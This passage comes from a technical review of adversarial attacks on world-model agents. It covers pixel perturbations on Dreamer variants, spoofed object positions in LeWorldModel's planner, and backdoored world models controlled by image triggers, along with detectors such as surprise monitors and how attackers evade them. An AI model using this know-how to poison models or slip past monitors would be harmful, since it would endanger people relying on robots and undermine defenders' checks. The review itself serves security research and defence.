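With a clean spread of 0.5, moving the mean by 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.5, while shrinking the spread to 0.1 without moving the mean gives 10.4. The attacker can therefore score highly by making the agent choose the right action more consistently, which may do no harm.

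Another problem is that the published procedure starts at the clean frame, where action change and feature drift are at their minimum and so have zero gradient. Any initial gradient must come from the randomness in z_t, so the one-step versions of these two attacks may move in a largely arbitrary direction. Starting from a random point, as many PGD attacks do, would avoid this. The results therefore show that value suppression matches this particular action attack, but a better action attack might do more damage.

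### Why lowering the critic's estimate changes the action

The strength of value suppression is surprising because a trained Dreamer agent does not use its critic to choose actions. Zhang and colleagues point out that the critic's values guide the actor's learning. *Dream to Control* (2019) reports that the original Dreamer's actor learns from gradients of the critic's values, passed back through the learned dynamics. But the critic's role in training cannot explain why an attack damages an agent whose weights are already fixed.

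Pixel changes that lower the critic's estimate probably affect the action through the features, which the actor and critic share. Suppose the critic's estimate is V = 3u and the action is a = 2u, where u is one of the features. A pixel change that lowers u by 0.1 lowers the estimate by 0.3 and the action by 0.2. If the action were instead a = 2w, where w is a different feature, and the pixel change did not change w, the estimate would still fall by 0.3 but the action would stay the same.

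Some overlap is expected. In the second version of Dreamer, gradients from the actor and critic do not reach the world model, so training them does not reshape the features (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*). Features that matter for the return often matter for the action too. If an upright pole appears to be falling, the expected return drops and the right response seems to be a hard push, which can topple the pole.

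A small test by Zhang and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. To find out which parts of an image the actor depended on, they covered one patch at a time and measured how far the actor's mean action moved. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, the target region accounted for 3.4% of this sensitivity on the clean image, averaged over the four agents. It accounted for 2.2% under value suppression and 2.4% under action change. Value suppression thus altered the actor's response about as much as the attack on the actor did, though the test covers only one frame of one task.

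Critic-guided false observations were the weaker kind in Schott and colleagues' highway simulation, where a driver can respond to a false alarm by slowing down. An agent balancing a pole has no equally safe response. This may explain part of the difference in results, although the agents and attacks also differ.

If an agent compares plans by their value estimates while acting, the critic could affect the action directly. But lowering every plan's estimate by the same amount would not change how the plans rank.

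### How long the memory keeps an error

If an attacker alters only frame 10, the posterior gives a wrong z₁₀, and the actor may choose a wrong action. Frame 11 is clean, but the agent computes h₁₁ from z₁₀, so its memory is wrong before it reads the frame. The clean frame corrects z₁₁ only partly, because the posterior also depends on h₁₁, and the remaining error passes into h₁₂. By contrast, an agent that stacks four frames drops the altered frame after four steps.

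If each step keeps a fraction λ of the error in memory, a fraction λ^k remains after k clean steps. Four clean steps reduce the error to 6% of its original size with λ = 0.5, and to 66% with λ = 0.9. An attacker who adds the same error at every step can build it up to 1/(1 − λ) times its size, which is 2 times with λ = 0.5 and 10 times with λ = 0.9.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of timing on four Control Suite tasks. The table averages their results over the five objectives.

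| Frames attacked | Share of frames | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half of the episode | 50% | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half of the episode | 50% | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Every second frame | 50% | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 25% | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth frame | 17% | 0.953 | 0.928 |

They attribute the greater harm of early attacks to errors that stay in the memory, but the physical situation could produce the same pattern. An attack in the first half may leave the robot lying on the ground, and an attack in the second half cannot remove reward the agent has already earned. Researchers could separate the two explanations by replacing the memory at the halfway point with one computed from clean frames, leaving the robot where it is. If the score then recovered, that would show that the memory was responsible.

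Attacking every fourth frame did little more damage to R2-Dreamer than random noise on the same frames, which gave 0.954. This suggests that errors fade quickly, since otherwise three clean frames between attacks would not have been enough to protect the agent. Sparse attacks in Atari games worked much better for Lin and colleagues, probably because they chose when to attack.

Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, measured persistence more directly in a small recurrent network. He altered only the first input, then divided the resulting error in the features by the error in a network without memory that received a fresh alteration at each step. The ratio was 2.26 after one step, 1.01 after two and 0.02 after five. In a version with a random component, which is closer to Dreamer's design, the ratio was 0.65 after one step. Neither network had learned a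 task, and small random weights make errors fade almost automatically. A trained agent has learned to retain useful information, so it may also retain errors for longer. Parmar also altered part of an image given to a real DreamerV3 agent, but only in a debugging setup with artificial images, and the action barely changed.

Persistence also depends on the type of agent. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that in a study of agents with tampered weights, R2-Dreamer's recurrent memory behaved differently from the limited observation window of TD-MPC2, another world-model agent, once the trigger disappeared.

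### Filtering the image and transferring the attack

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of cleaning each frame before the agent reads it: JPEG compression, a median filter (which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood) and added random noise. They measured how much of the lost score each one restored:

recovery = (defended score − attacked score) / (clean score − attacked score)

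If an attack lowers a score from 900 to 300 and a filter raises it to 600, the recovery is 0.5. A negative value means the filter lowered the score further.

JPEG compression and the median filter recovered the most against an attacker who did not know about the defence, though never everything. An attacker who knows the defence can include it in the gradient calculation, using an approximation where the filter has no usable gradient. Both filters then lost much of their benefit. Random noise lost less, but only because it had offered little to begin with, and its recovery was sometimes negative.

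Filters helped most in a task where the arm slides a plate and least in one where the agent balances a pole. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the plate stays recognisable after smoothing, whereas the thin pole blurs together with the noise.

A defender could also use the world model to check for suspicious frames. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2026) uses a model's measure of surprise to reject noisy sensor input, and tests this on DreamerV3 among others. An attack that maximises prediction mismatch is designed to produce surprise, so such a check should catch it more easily than the other four attacks. An attacker who expected the check could choose a different objective and add a penalty for surprise, although the penalty would probably weaken the attack.

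The attacks require the victim's weights, but perturbations computed on one Dreamer agent also harmed the others. In a task where an arm reaches for an easy target, perturbations computed on Dreamer-InfoNCE reduced the average robustness of the other three agents to about 0.24, compared with about 0.45 for those computed on Dreamer. Value suppression and action entropy transferred best, and prediction mismatch transferred worst. The four agents had the same size, structure and training budget, which favours transfer.

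### Searching for better attack settings

The comparison between objectives also depends on how well the attacker chooses the other settings. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice by searching over five attack methods, the budget, the number of steps and restarts, and whether to focus more effort on frames where the agent is confident. The search starts with settings that worked on agents with similar internal behaviour. A small language model then proposes changes based on the results, and the program tests promising candidates in more episodes. Each candidate's score rises with lost reward and changed actions, and falls with running time and variation between episodes.

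Damage is the lost return divided by one plus the absolute value of the clean return. It can exceed 1 when scores become negative. For example, a fall from 20 to −21 in Pong gives 41/21, or about 1.95.

| Search method, third version of Dreamer | 26 Atari games | Atari without Private Eye | 20 Control Suite tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.446 | 0.413 | 0.352 |
| Automated search adapted from language-model attacks | 0.497 | 0.418 | 0.319 |
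| WMAttack | 1.034 | 0.789 | 0.682 |

WMAttack's value of 7.146 on the game Private Eye inflates the Atari average. Without that game, WMAttack still does nearly twice as much damage as the other methods. It also took about twice as long to run as they did on the Control Suite. The benefit of its two main components is less certain. In a separate comparison on Atari, the full program reached 0.665 and a version without either component reached 0.615.

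On a harder version of the reaching task, random search found an attack that cut the return by 6%, while Guo and colleagues found one that cut it by 86%. Better-tuned attacks could therefore easily change the differences of a few hundredths between objectives in ARB4WM.

The results also show that the share of changed actions is a poor measure of harm. On the easier reaching task, the best attack noticeably shifted the action in 94% of steps but reduced the return by only 14%. In Pong, an attack that changed 32% of actions caused a nearly total defeat.

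Guo and colleagues also found effective attacks on three other world-model agents. The average damage was 0.621 for TD-MPC2 on ten Control Suite tasks. On ten Atari games each, it was 0.539 for the second version of Dreamer and 0.550 for IRIS.

### Changing the features directly

Researchers can also alter the features h_t or z_t directly while the agent is running. This helps show whether a weakness lies in the encoder or the actor, which the effect of a pixel attack on the action doesn't reveal by itself. Suppose a pixel change of 0.01 shifts the action by 0.1 in two agents. In the first, the encoder turns the pixel change into a feature change of 0.5, and the actor shifts the action by 0.2 per unit of feature change. In the second, the feature change is only 0.02, but the actor shifts the action by 5 per unit. The first agent needs a more stable encoder, and the second needs a more stable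 actor. Adding the same small change to the features of both agents would reveal this difference.

A researcher can also use the method to test the memory by altering h_t once, leaving every frame clean and counting the steps until the features return to normal. But the method can overstate the danger, because some combinations of features do not correspond to any image the camera could produce. An attacker limited to pixels has to find an image that produces the desired features, as Bhosikar and colleagues do when they make a planner misjudge the position of one object.

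*Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the ARB4WM team, calls the resulting errors "hallucination-driven" policy failure. Its Latent Space Attack disturbs only the perception module, which turns images into features, so the attacker does not need access to the full model. A second attack links perturbations across frames so that the agent's memory and predictions amplify them. The experiments covered the original Dreamer and an older world-model agent.

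An attacker can disturb the perception module by altering its input or overwriting its output, which require very different access. Overwriting the output usually requires access to the agent's computer, and an attacker with that access does not need such a subtle attack. The exception is a system in which the camera unit computes the features and sends them to a separate computer that runs the policy. An attacker on that connection could change the features without controlling either machine. Fan and colleagues' attack on a wheeled robot shows how harmful such changes can be. Signing the camera frames would not protect the connection, because the attacker changes the data after the encoder has read the frame.

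## A false object position planted in a planning agent's features

Bhosikar and colleagues attack LeWorldModel, a small world model that plans its actions instead of using a trained policy. They steer its features towards those of a scene in which one object is somewhere else, so that the agent works towards the wrong outcome. The feature-drift attack on Dreamer, by contrast, does not steer the features towards a chosen target.

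### How LeWorldModel plans

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) trains its system on recorded camera frames and actions, without rewards. An encoder turns each frame into a feature vector, and a predictor uses this vector and an action to predict the next frame's vector. If the system were trained only to predict accurately, the encoder could give every image the same vector, which would be easy to predict but useless. A second training term prevents this by keeping the vectors spread out.

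To set a task, the user supplies a goal image, such as a picture of a block in its final position. The planner encodes the current camera frame and the goal image, then searches for actions that minimise

C(a_1, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

where ẑ_H is the predicted vector after the last action and z_g is the vector of the goal image. Suppose the vectors have only two numbers and the goal is (5, 2). A plan that should end at (4, 2) costs 1, and one that should end at (5, 5) costs 9, so the planner picks the first. If an attacker shifts the goal vector to (5, 6), the costs become 17 and 1, and the planner picks the other plan.

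Most of the experiments use Push-T, a two-dimensional task in which a round pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given position. The planner draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, draws 300 new ones similar to those, and repeats this for up to 30 rounds. Each plan covers 25 time steps, and the planner carries it out in full before making another. Episodes are limited to 50 time steps, so it normally plans only twice.

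LeWorldModel is closely related to reinforcement learning agents but is not strictly one, because it learns from recorded data and never receives a reward. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning and this kind of planning as two approaches to the same control problem. The planner takes the place of the policy and, like a policy, depends entirely on the learned features.

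### How the features represent the block

To find out what the features respond to, Bhosikar and colleagues re-rendered each of 4,000 Push-T scenes with a single thing changed. Moving the block one pixel shifted the feature vector by 0.82 on average, while moving the pusher one pixel shifted it by 0.28. The feature vectors of two unrelated scenes were typically 19.7 apart.

They also copied the block's position and angle from one scene into another. This alone reproduced 99% of the average squared distance between the two scenes. Copying only the block's position reproduced 90%, only its angle 61%, and only the pusher's position 44%. The shares add up to more than 100% because each comes from a separate swap and their effects overlap.

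These results seem to contradict a finding by Hu, Dubost and colleagues (*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, 2026). They compared pairs of frames and found that distances between LeWorldModel's feature vectors barely reflected how different the physical scenes were. The rank correlation was 0.13 on Push-T and 0.00 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. A correlation of 1 would mean that feature distance and physical difference put the pairs in the same order.

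Bhosikar and colleagues attribute the low figure on Push-T to a ceiling on feature distance. Moving the block 16 pixels already produces 59% of the feature distance between unrelated scenes, and moving it 32 pixels produces 88%, so the distance can hardly grow after that. The correlation was 0.41 among the closest 5% of pairs and 0.11 among the rest. Both findings can be right, because the features give the planner little guidance when the block is far from its goal but respond strongly to small displacements, which are the ones the attacker wants to fake.

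The direction in which the features shift when the block moves depends on where the block is. Suppose an encoder represents the block's position as a point on a circle. Moving the block to the right shifts the features sideways at the top of the circle, but downwards a quarter of the way round. An edit that erases sideways changes would hide the block's movement at the first point but not at the second.

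LeWorldModel's features curve in a similar way. Bhosikar and colleagues compared the direction in which the features move when the block starts to shift with the direction of their total change after a longer shift. The cosine between the two directions (1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles) was above 0.9 after 2 pixels, 0.65 after 16 and 0.28 after 32. Capturing 90% of the response to the block's position across all scenes took 52 of the about 101 directions that the features actually use.

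An attacker therefore cannot falsify the block's position everywhere with one linear edit to the encoder. When Bhosikar and colleagues tried such edits, either briefly retraining the predictor undid them or the prediction error jumped. Constant pixel masks like those used in Atari games would probably have the same problem, but the researchers did not test any.

A change fitted to a single image avoids the problem because it needs the right direction for only one scene. Within a scene, the directions for the block and the pusher are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.12 to 0.21, so the attacker can change the block's position in the features without changing the pusher's much.

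### Fitting a false position to one image

The attacker re-renders the scene from the real image with the block moved, and encodes the result to get the target features. They then use PGD to alter the real image, within the pixel budget, to bring its features as close as possible to the target.

Copying another image's features is an older idea. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Sabour and colleagues altered one picture slightly so that a classifier's internal activations resembled those it produced for a different picture.

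The attacker needs the encoder's weights, and anyone can download the official Push-T model (72.3 MB) from Hugging Face's *lewm-pusht* page under an open licence. Fitting one image took 0.46 seconds on a graphics card, or 0.10 seconds with fewer search steps and almost the same success rate. Rendering the false scene is harder for an outsider because it requires a simulator and the objects' true positions. Bhosikar and colleagues expect that an attacker could estimate these positions from the image, but they did not test this.

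To check the result, they trained a separate small network to estimate the positions of the block and the pusher from the features. The attack never used this network. The attack counts as a success if the network's estimate of the block's position is closer to the false position than to the true one.

| False scene | Budget | Success rate | Typical error in the pusher's position |
|---|---|---|---|
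| Block moved 9 pixels | 4/255 | 95% | 3 pixels |
| Block moved 17 pixels | 4/255 | 73% | 6 pixels |
| Block moved 17 pixels | 8/255 | 98% | 6 pixels |
| Block moved 35 pixels | 4/255 | 24% | 16 pixels |
| Block moved 35 pixels | 8/255 | 90% | 12 pixels |
| Block turned 45° | 4/255 | 81% | 9 pixels |
| Pusher moved 9 pixels | 4/255 | 90% | Not applicable |

The abstract's range of 73% to 95% at 4/255 omits the 24% for a 35-pixel shift. Large shifts at this budget also disturb the pusher's apparent position, so the attack becomes less selective as well as less reliable. Random noise of 8/255 had the intended effect in fewer than 1% of scenes.

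At very small budgets, the pusher's position is easier to fake than the block's. At 1/255, the attack faked the pusher's position in 54% of scenes. The pusher is probably easier to fake because the features respond less to it. By the averages above, a shift of 9 pixels requires a feature change of about 2.5 for the pusher and 7.4 for the block.

### What the false position does to the plan

The attacker can alter the planner's goal image, which makes it push the block to the wrong place, or its camera frames, which makes it misjudge where the block is now. Bhosikar and colleagues tested both attacks in 300 Push-T episodes with a false shift of 17 pixels, twice the error the task allows. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the block reached its true goal. In the "perfect fake" column, the planner received an actual rendering of the false scene.

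| Altered image | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | Perfect fake | Random noise, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | 87.0 | 32.3 | 21.3 | 18.3 | 87.7 |
| Camera frames | 87.0 | 35.3 | 25.3 | 27.0 | 88.3 |

An invisible change to one picture before the episode thus did most of the damage that swapping the picture could have done. It also tended to steer the block toward the false goal. At 8/255, the block ended up closer to the false goal than to the true one in 65% of episodes.

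The success rates for spoofing understate the harm to the plan. With a 35-pixel shift at 4/255, the features placed the block closer to the false position in only 24% of scenes, yet planning success fell to 25.0%, lower than with the 17-pixel shift. This is because a partial shift can still ruin the plan. If the features place the block 15 pixels from its true goal, the 35-pixel spoof counts as a failure, but the error is well outside the 9 pixels that the task tolerates.

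The planner resists random noise, but it is not robust in general. In a Push-T test that Maes and colleagues report in *stable-worldmodel*, LeWorldModel succeeded in 50.8% of episodes under normal conditions. Changing the colour, size or shape of one element of the scene lowered this to between 6% and 26%. However, anyone watching would see such a change, and it would not let the attacker choose where the block goes.

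### Why the Cube task suffers less

Bhosikar and colleagues repeated the goal-image attack on three more tasks. In Two-Room, a dot has to move through a door to a target, and in Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose. The second column shows the share of the squared feature distance to the false scene that the attack covered, and the other columns show the percentage of successful episodes.

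| Task | Distance covered at 8/255 | No attack | 8/255 | Perfect fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97% | 87.0 | 21.3 | 18.3 |
| Two-Room | 86% | 86.0 | 30.0 | 38.4 |
| Reacher | 82% | 61.2 | 26.0 | 17.6 |
| Cube | 97% | 70.0 | 53.2 | 55.6 |

On Cube, the attack falsified the features as completely as on Push-T, but success fell by only 17 points. Perfectly faked features did no more damage than the attack, so the task, rather than the pixel search, limited the damage.

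In 73.2% of the Cube episodes, the cube started within 4 centimetres of its goal, which counts as reaching it. The planner can succeed in these episodes by leaving the cube alone, so the false goal can cause a failure only if the planner carries the cube out of the permitted area. Success in these episodes fell from 81.4% to 62.3%.

The remaining 67 episodes require the cube to move, but the planner is bad at moving it. It succeeded in only 38.8% of these episodes without an attack and in 28.4% under attack. A planner that often fails to move the cube to the true goal will often fail to move it to a false one too. With so few episodes, the 10-point drop could also be due to chance.

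The Reacher results show how a small rendering difference can spoil this kind of test. The simulator drew the checked floor in a slightly different position from the one in the training images, which changed the encoder's output more than moving the arm by 23 degrees did. Replacing the goal image with a new rendering of the same pose cut success from 56.0% to 27.3%. Bhosikar and colleagues therefore took their false Reacher scenes from recorded frames. An attacker with an inaccurate simulator might still cause failures, but would have less control over them.

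### What the surprise monitor catches

LeWorldModel can measure its surprise while it runs, as the squared distance between the features it predicted for the next frame and the features of the frame that arrives. Maes and colleagues showed that surprise rises sharply when an object jumps to a random place, and much less when it changes colour.

Bhosikar and colleagues tested surprise as an alarm on 498 short Push-T clips, with the block falsely shifted by 17 pixels. They set the threshold so that 5% of clean clips would trigger the alarm.

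| Altered images | Increase in surprise at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 | Attacked clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One camera frame | 23, 70 and 116 times | 100%, at all three budgets |
| Every camera frame | 3.4, 5.4 and 5.6 times | 44%, 57% and 59% |
| Goal image | None | None |

Suppose the block moves from position 100 to 103 and then to 106. An attacker who falsifies only the middle frame shows the agent 100, 120 and 106, which looks like a sudden jump. If the attacker falsifies every frame, the agent sees 117, 120 and 123, and the block seems to move normally. The surprise still rises in the second case because the pixel changes do not produce exactly the intended false position in every frame.

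The goal image never triggers the alarm because the predictor makes no prediction about it. An attacker could replace it with any other picture without affecting this monitor. The change needs to be invisible only if a person or another program looks at the goal image.

The monitor does make the camera attack harder. Without it, the attacker only has to alter the frames the planner uses to make a plan. If the monitor checks every frame, those few altered frames stand out as isolated jumps, so the attacker has to alter the rest too. At 0.10 seconds per image, one graphics card could keep up with about ten frames per second. An attack that begins mid-episode would probably also cause a visible jump in its first frame, but the tests did not cover this case.

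Even without an attack, a plan can fail when prediction error is low. In *stable-worldmodel*, Maes and colleagues found that prediction errors in successful and failed Push-T episodes largely overlapped.

Bhosikar and colleagues suggest comparing the features of the goal image with those of the first camera frame, smoothing the images, or training the encoder on attacked images, but they did not test any of these defences. Signing the goal image when the user creates it would be a simpler precaution, since the image doesn't change during the task. This would fail only against an attacker who altered the image before the user signed it.

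### A world model that arrives already poisoned

Trained world models are easy to obtain, which also helps an attacker who distributes a tampered copy that a trigger in the input later controls. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) used a small red patch in the image as the default trigger. The victim never sees the patch while training or testing the system on clean data.

The poisoned encoder sends every image with the trigger to roughly the same point in feature space, called the anchor, whatever else the image shows. LeWorldModel's curved features don't prevent this, because the attacker retrains the whole network instead of making one linear edit. The anchor is an average of ordinary features, so it lies in a region that the victim's system normally encounters.

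Reaching the anchor does not yet determine the action, because the victim's own planner or policy chooses it. The attacker therefore also changes what the model predicts near the anchor:

- For a planner such as LeWorldModel's, the attacker trains the model against an imitation of the planner's search, until plans that start with the attacker's chosen action appear cheapest.
- For a Dreamer agent, the chosen action appears to keep the agent where it is, and every other action appears to lead to a bad state with no way out. When the victim trains a new actor on the model's imagined sequences, the actor learns to choose that action near the anchor.

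The next table gives the percentage of successful episodes with LeWorldModel. The last column is a control, in which Riaño and colleagues showed the same trigger to clean models given some extra training.

| Task | Original model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger | Clean model, before and after adding the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 90.0 | 82.0 | 1.3 | 96 and 94 |
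| Reacher | 81.0 | 78.0 | 10.7 | 81 and 52 |
| Two-Room | 88.0 | 86.7 | 28.7 | 87 and 87 |
| Cube | 72.0 | 66.7 | 24.7 | 68 and 60 |

On Push-T, the trigger alone did almost no harm, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the loss. On Reacher, the red patch also lowered a clean model's success by 29 points, so only the rest of the loss is evidence of poisoning. Still, the planner's actions on Reacher followed the attacker's chosen direction closely with the poisoned model and not at all with the clean one.

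The results with Dreamer were similar. In a walking task, a new actor trained on the poisoned model had a return of 961 without the trigger and 42 with it. On a four-legged robot, the poisoning was less well hidden because the return without the trigger was 519, compared with 697 for a clean model.

The effect stops when the trigger patch disappears. In a Reacher test, the planner followed the attacker's direction only while the patch was in the image, and then completed the original task.

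### What survives later training

The Dreamer results show that the poisoning survives when the victim trains a new actor and a new reward predictor. It also survives a change of task, though the attacker's control becomes less precise. Riaño and colleagues poisoned a model using the walking task and then used it to train an actor to run. When the trigger was present, four of the six joints followed the attacker's chosen action and two moved in the opposite direction. The return still fell from 445 to 40, so an attacker can stop the agent from doing its task without exact control of its joints.

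A victim might train the downloaded model further on clean data to try to remove the poison. On Reacher, this reduced the share of triggered steps that closely followed the attacker's direction from 95% to 39%. But the agent still succeeded only 8% of the time with the trigger, compared with 81% without it. In the walking task, a moderate amount of further training had no effect on the attacker's control.

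Much stronger retraining removed the backdoor. The walker then earned 648 without the trigger and 670 with it, but lost about a third of its ordinary return. The same retraining reduced the return of an actor on a clean model to 156, so it is a risky precaution for someone who does not know whether the model is poisoned.

*TrojanWorld* (2026) describes another poisoned world model, which responds to a physical trigger, and tests it on three agent systems. Again, no clean-up procedure completely removed the attack without reducing ordinary performance.

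### Checking a downloaded model

A victim can check a model for poisoning by measuring how well it predicts and reconstructs clean images. Riaño and colleagues used these measures to compare four poisoned Dreamer models with seven clean ones. Three of the poisoned models fell within the normal range on every measure, and the fourth did not. A poisoned model can therefore pass the check, but the sample is too small to estimate how often that would happen.

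Another check looks for the trigger while the system is running. It blends each incoming image with several clean ones and compares the resulting features. The features of an ordinary image change with each blend, whereas those of an image with a strong trigger stay near the anchor. The check perfectly separated images with the trigger from those without it, both for the red patch and for a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Riaño and colleagues then trained a poisoned model whose trigger stops working when the image is blended. The check did no better than chance against this model, and the trigger still took control in 96% of episodes.

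They also searched for hidden triggers by looking for a small image change that sends many different images to one point. This worked when they gave the program the anchor's location, which a real victim would not know. Without that information, the scores of clean and poisoned models overlapped.

A planner can also compare each predicted outcome with the next camera frame, much like the surprise monitor, but by then it has already carried out the first bad action. Even if the alarm is immediate, the robot needs a safe fallback that does not depend on the suspect model, because a moving machine cannot always just stop.

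### Access and evidence compared

The three routes require different things of the attacker. The Push-T figures allow only a rough comparison of the attacks' strength, because they come from separate experiments with different baselines, and the poisoning attack also had a different aim.

| | Altered goal image | Altered camera frames | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access before use | One image file | None | The model file, before the victim downloads it |
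| Access during use | None | The frames that the planner or monitor reads | A way to make the trigger appear |
| Knowledge | Encoder weights and the goal scene | Encoder weights and the current scene | The type of planner or policy, but not the victim's task |
| Computation during use | None | A new search for each frame | None |
| Push-T success | 87.0% to 32.3%, at 4/255 | 87.0% to 35.3%, at 4/255 | 82.0% to 1.3%, with a red patch |
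| Model file | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |

The trigger for the poisoned model has to be more conspicuous than the image changes Bhosikar and colleagues used against an untouched model, which were only 4/255 per pixel. On Reacher, a trigger pattern limited to 32/255 per pixel worked without spoiling the model's ordinary performance. With a limit of 8/255, the trigger still worked, but average success on clean images fell to 45% and varied widely between training runs. However, the same trigger works in any scene, while Bhosikar and colleagues' attacker has to fit the change to each image.

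The trigger could in principle be an object placed in front of the camera, which would require no access to the robot's software. Riaño and colleagues tested only triggers inserted into the images or rendered in the simulator.

The routes also leave different evidence. A poisoned model stays on the victim's computer, but if the attacker was the original publisher, the victim has no trusted copy to compare it with. An altered goal image also remains if the operator saves it, and a new photograph of the same scene should give clearly different features. Altered camera frames are lost unless the system records the encoder's input. A recording made at the camera, before the attacker changes the frames, would not show the alteration.

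## What makes an attack detectable, studied through illusory attacks

LeWorldModel's surprise monitor flagged every clip that contained a single altered camera frame, even at a budget of 2/255. People cannot see such a change, but a program that predicts the next frame can catch it at once. Papers call attacks "stealthy" for at least four different reasons:

- The altered input looks like the original. Pixel budgets aim for this.
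- The attacker changes few steps or few parts of the input, as Lin and colleagues did when they perturbed a quarter of the frames.
- The scene looks ordinary, like a kitchen with a plate on the counter.
- The observations obey the environment's rules, so each one could have followed from the last observation and action.

An attack can have one of these properties without the others. A plate on a counter is easy to see but looks ordinary, while an invisible pixel change can make a block seem to jump across the table.

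### Images that look alike

Korkmaz measured the visibility of attacks in Atari games with LPIPS, which compares a trained network's internal activations on the original and altered images to approximate how different they look to a person. One attack was the Carlini–Wagner method, which uses gradients to find the smallest change that alters the agent's action. The others were ordinary image changes, such as blurring or brightening the picture, rotating it by a few degrees, or shifting it by a pixel or two.

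The table compares the gradient attack with a change of perspective that moves each corner of the picture by at most 3 pixels. An impact of 1 means the lowest possible score.

| Game | Gradient attack: impact | Gradient attack: distance | Perspective: impact | Perspective: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0.98 | 0.066 | 1.00 | 0.040 |
| James Bond | 0.45 | 0.262 | 0.87 | 0.012 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 0.613 | 1.00 | 0.014 |
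| River Raid | 0.93 | 0.271 | 0.97 | 0.042 |
| Time Pilot | 0.57 | 0.134 | 0.62 | 0.044 |

The perspective change did at least as much damage on average as the gradient attack in every game, at a smaller perceptual distance. Blurring, however, altered the image more visibly than the gradient attack did in Bank Heist and Time Pilot. None of these ordinary changes requires access to the policy, but the settings differ between games, so an attacker might have to try several settings and watch the score.

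A fixed shift would probably also pass most checks on movement. If every object appears two pixels too far left, a ball that moves three pixels still seems to move three pixels. A camera knocked out of position could do similar harm without an attacker.

### Changing the numbers that matter most

*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, an attack designed to stay stealthy by avoiding unnecessary changes. It trains a mask that concentrates the perturbation on the most important parts of a robot's state, such as particular joint angles. The victim's gradients determine the direction of each change, so the attacker needs the victim's weights.

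On two simulated four-legged robots, STAR lowered the reward by 34% and 45%. The best of the other gradient attacks lowered it by 28% and 38%, and random noise by about 1% on both. STAR therefore uses its budget efficiently, but the comparison measures reward, speed and falls, not whether anyone would notice the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also try to prove that successful attacks have to be stealthy, but their proof does not establish this because its condition holds for any attack. The condition depends on the sum, over all actions, of the differences between the action probabilities with and without the attack. This sum is always zero, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1.

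Changing only a few numbers could even make an attack easier to detect. These robots receive both joint angles and joint speeds every 10 milliseconds. If an attacker raises one angle by 0.02 radians in a single step, the joint appears to have turned 2 radians per second faster than it did. The speed reading won't match unless the attacker changes it too.

### Impossible movements and accumulating evidence

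Suppose an agent in cell 3 of a corridor moves one cell to the right. An attacker changes the camera image by at most 4/255 per pixel, so that the agent's network places it in cell 5 instead of cell 4. The image looks normal, but the agent appears to have moved two cells in one step, which the rules do not allow. Making the pixel change smaller does not hide this violation, because the attack works only if it changes what the network infers from the image, and a monitor can check that same inference.

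*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example in a small grid with lava. The attacker lures the agent into the lava by changing one coordinate by one cell in a single observation. But the agent has just moved forward, and the altered observation makes it look as if it jumped diagonally.

In a noisy world, one strange observation may prove nothing, but evidence adds up. At each step, a detector can compare how likely the new observation is under an attack and under the normal rules, and add the logarithms of these ratios:

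L = Σ_t ln [ P_attack(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t) / P_normal(o_{t+1} | o_t, a_t) ]

During an attack, each step adds to the log-likelihood ratio of attack to normal rules. The average addition is the KL divergence between the two distributions, measured in nats (natural-log units). At 0.05 nats per step, the expected total after 100 steps is 5. A total of 5 means that the observations are e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under the attack as under the normal rules.

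If a sensor has bell-curve noise, an attacker who shifts each reading by about a third of the noise's standard deviation produces 0.05 nats per step. A detector with a threshold that allows 3% false alarms catches about 38% of these attacks after 25 steps and about 90% after 100. This calculation favours the detector because it assumes the defender knows how the attack shifts the readings.

Attacking only a quarter of the steps would cut the expected evidence to a quarter if each attacked step were no easier to detect than before. However, isolated false observations can be easier to detect, as LeWorldModel's single altered frames were.

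### A detector that watches the actions

In 2021, Tekgul and colleagues published a detector that monitors the agent's actions instead of the images. The operator records 12 clean games and counts how often each action follows another. They then set a threshold based on how much these frequencies vary in another 24 clean games. During play, the program computes the KL divergence between the current game's frequencies and the recorded ones, and raises an alarm if it stays above the threshold.

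At ε = 0.01, the detector caught all five tested attacks in Pong without a false alarm, including attacks with constant masks. In Freeway, it missed up to half of the attacked games, because some attacks changed too few actions. Breakout games often ended before the frequencies settled, and about 30% of the alarms for the DQN agent were false under most attacks. Tekgul and colleagues chose the detector's settings separately for each agent to get the best scores, so it could perform worse against a new attack.

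They also tested having the operator stop a Pong game as soon as the alarm went off. At ε = 0.02, the smoothness-trained agent lost at least 90% of games under every attack. With the detector, it lost none, because a stopped game did not count as a loss. This measure is generous for Pong and would not suit a moving car. The detector is also slow, because in Pong it ignores the first 400 steps and then evaluates windows of 200 steps.

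An attacker who knows about the detector can perturb fewer frames, but this weakens the attack. Tekgul and colleagues add that an attacker might also escape detection by using a few well-placed perturbations to steer the agent into a chosen state.

### Attacks that obey the rules

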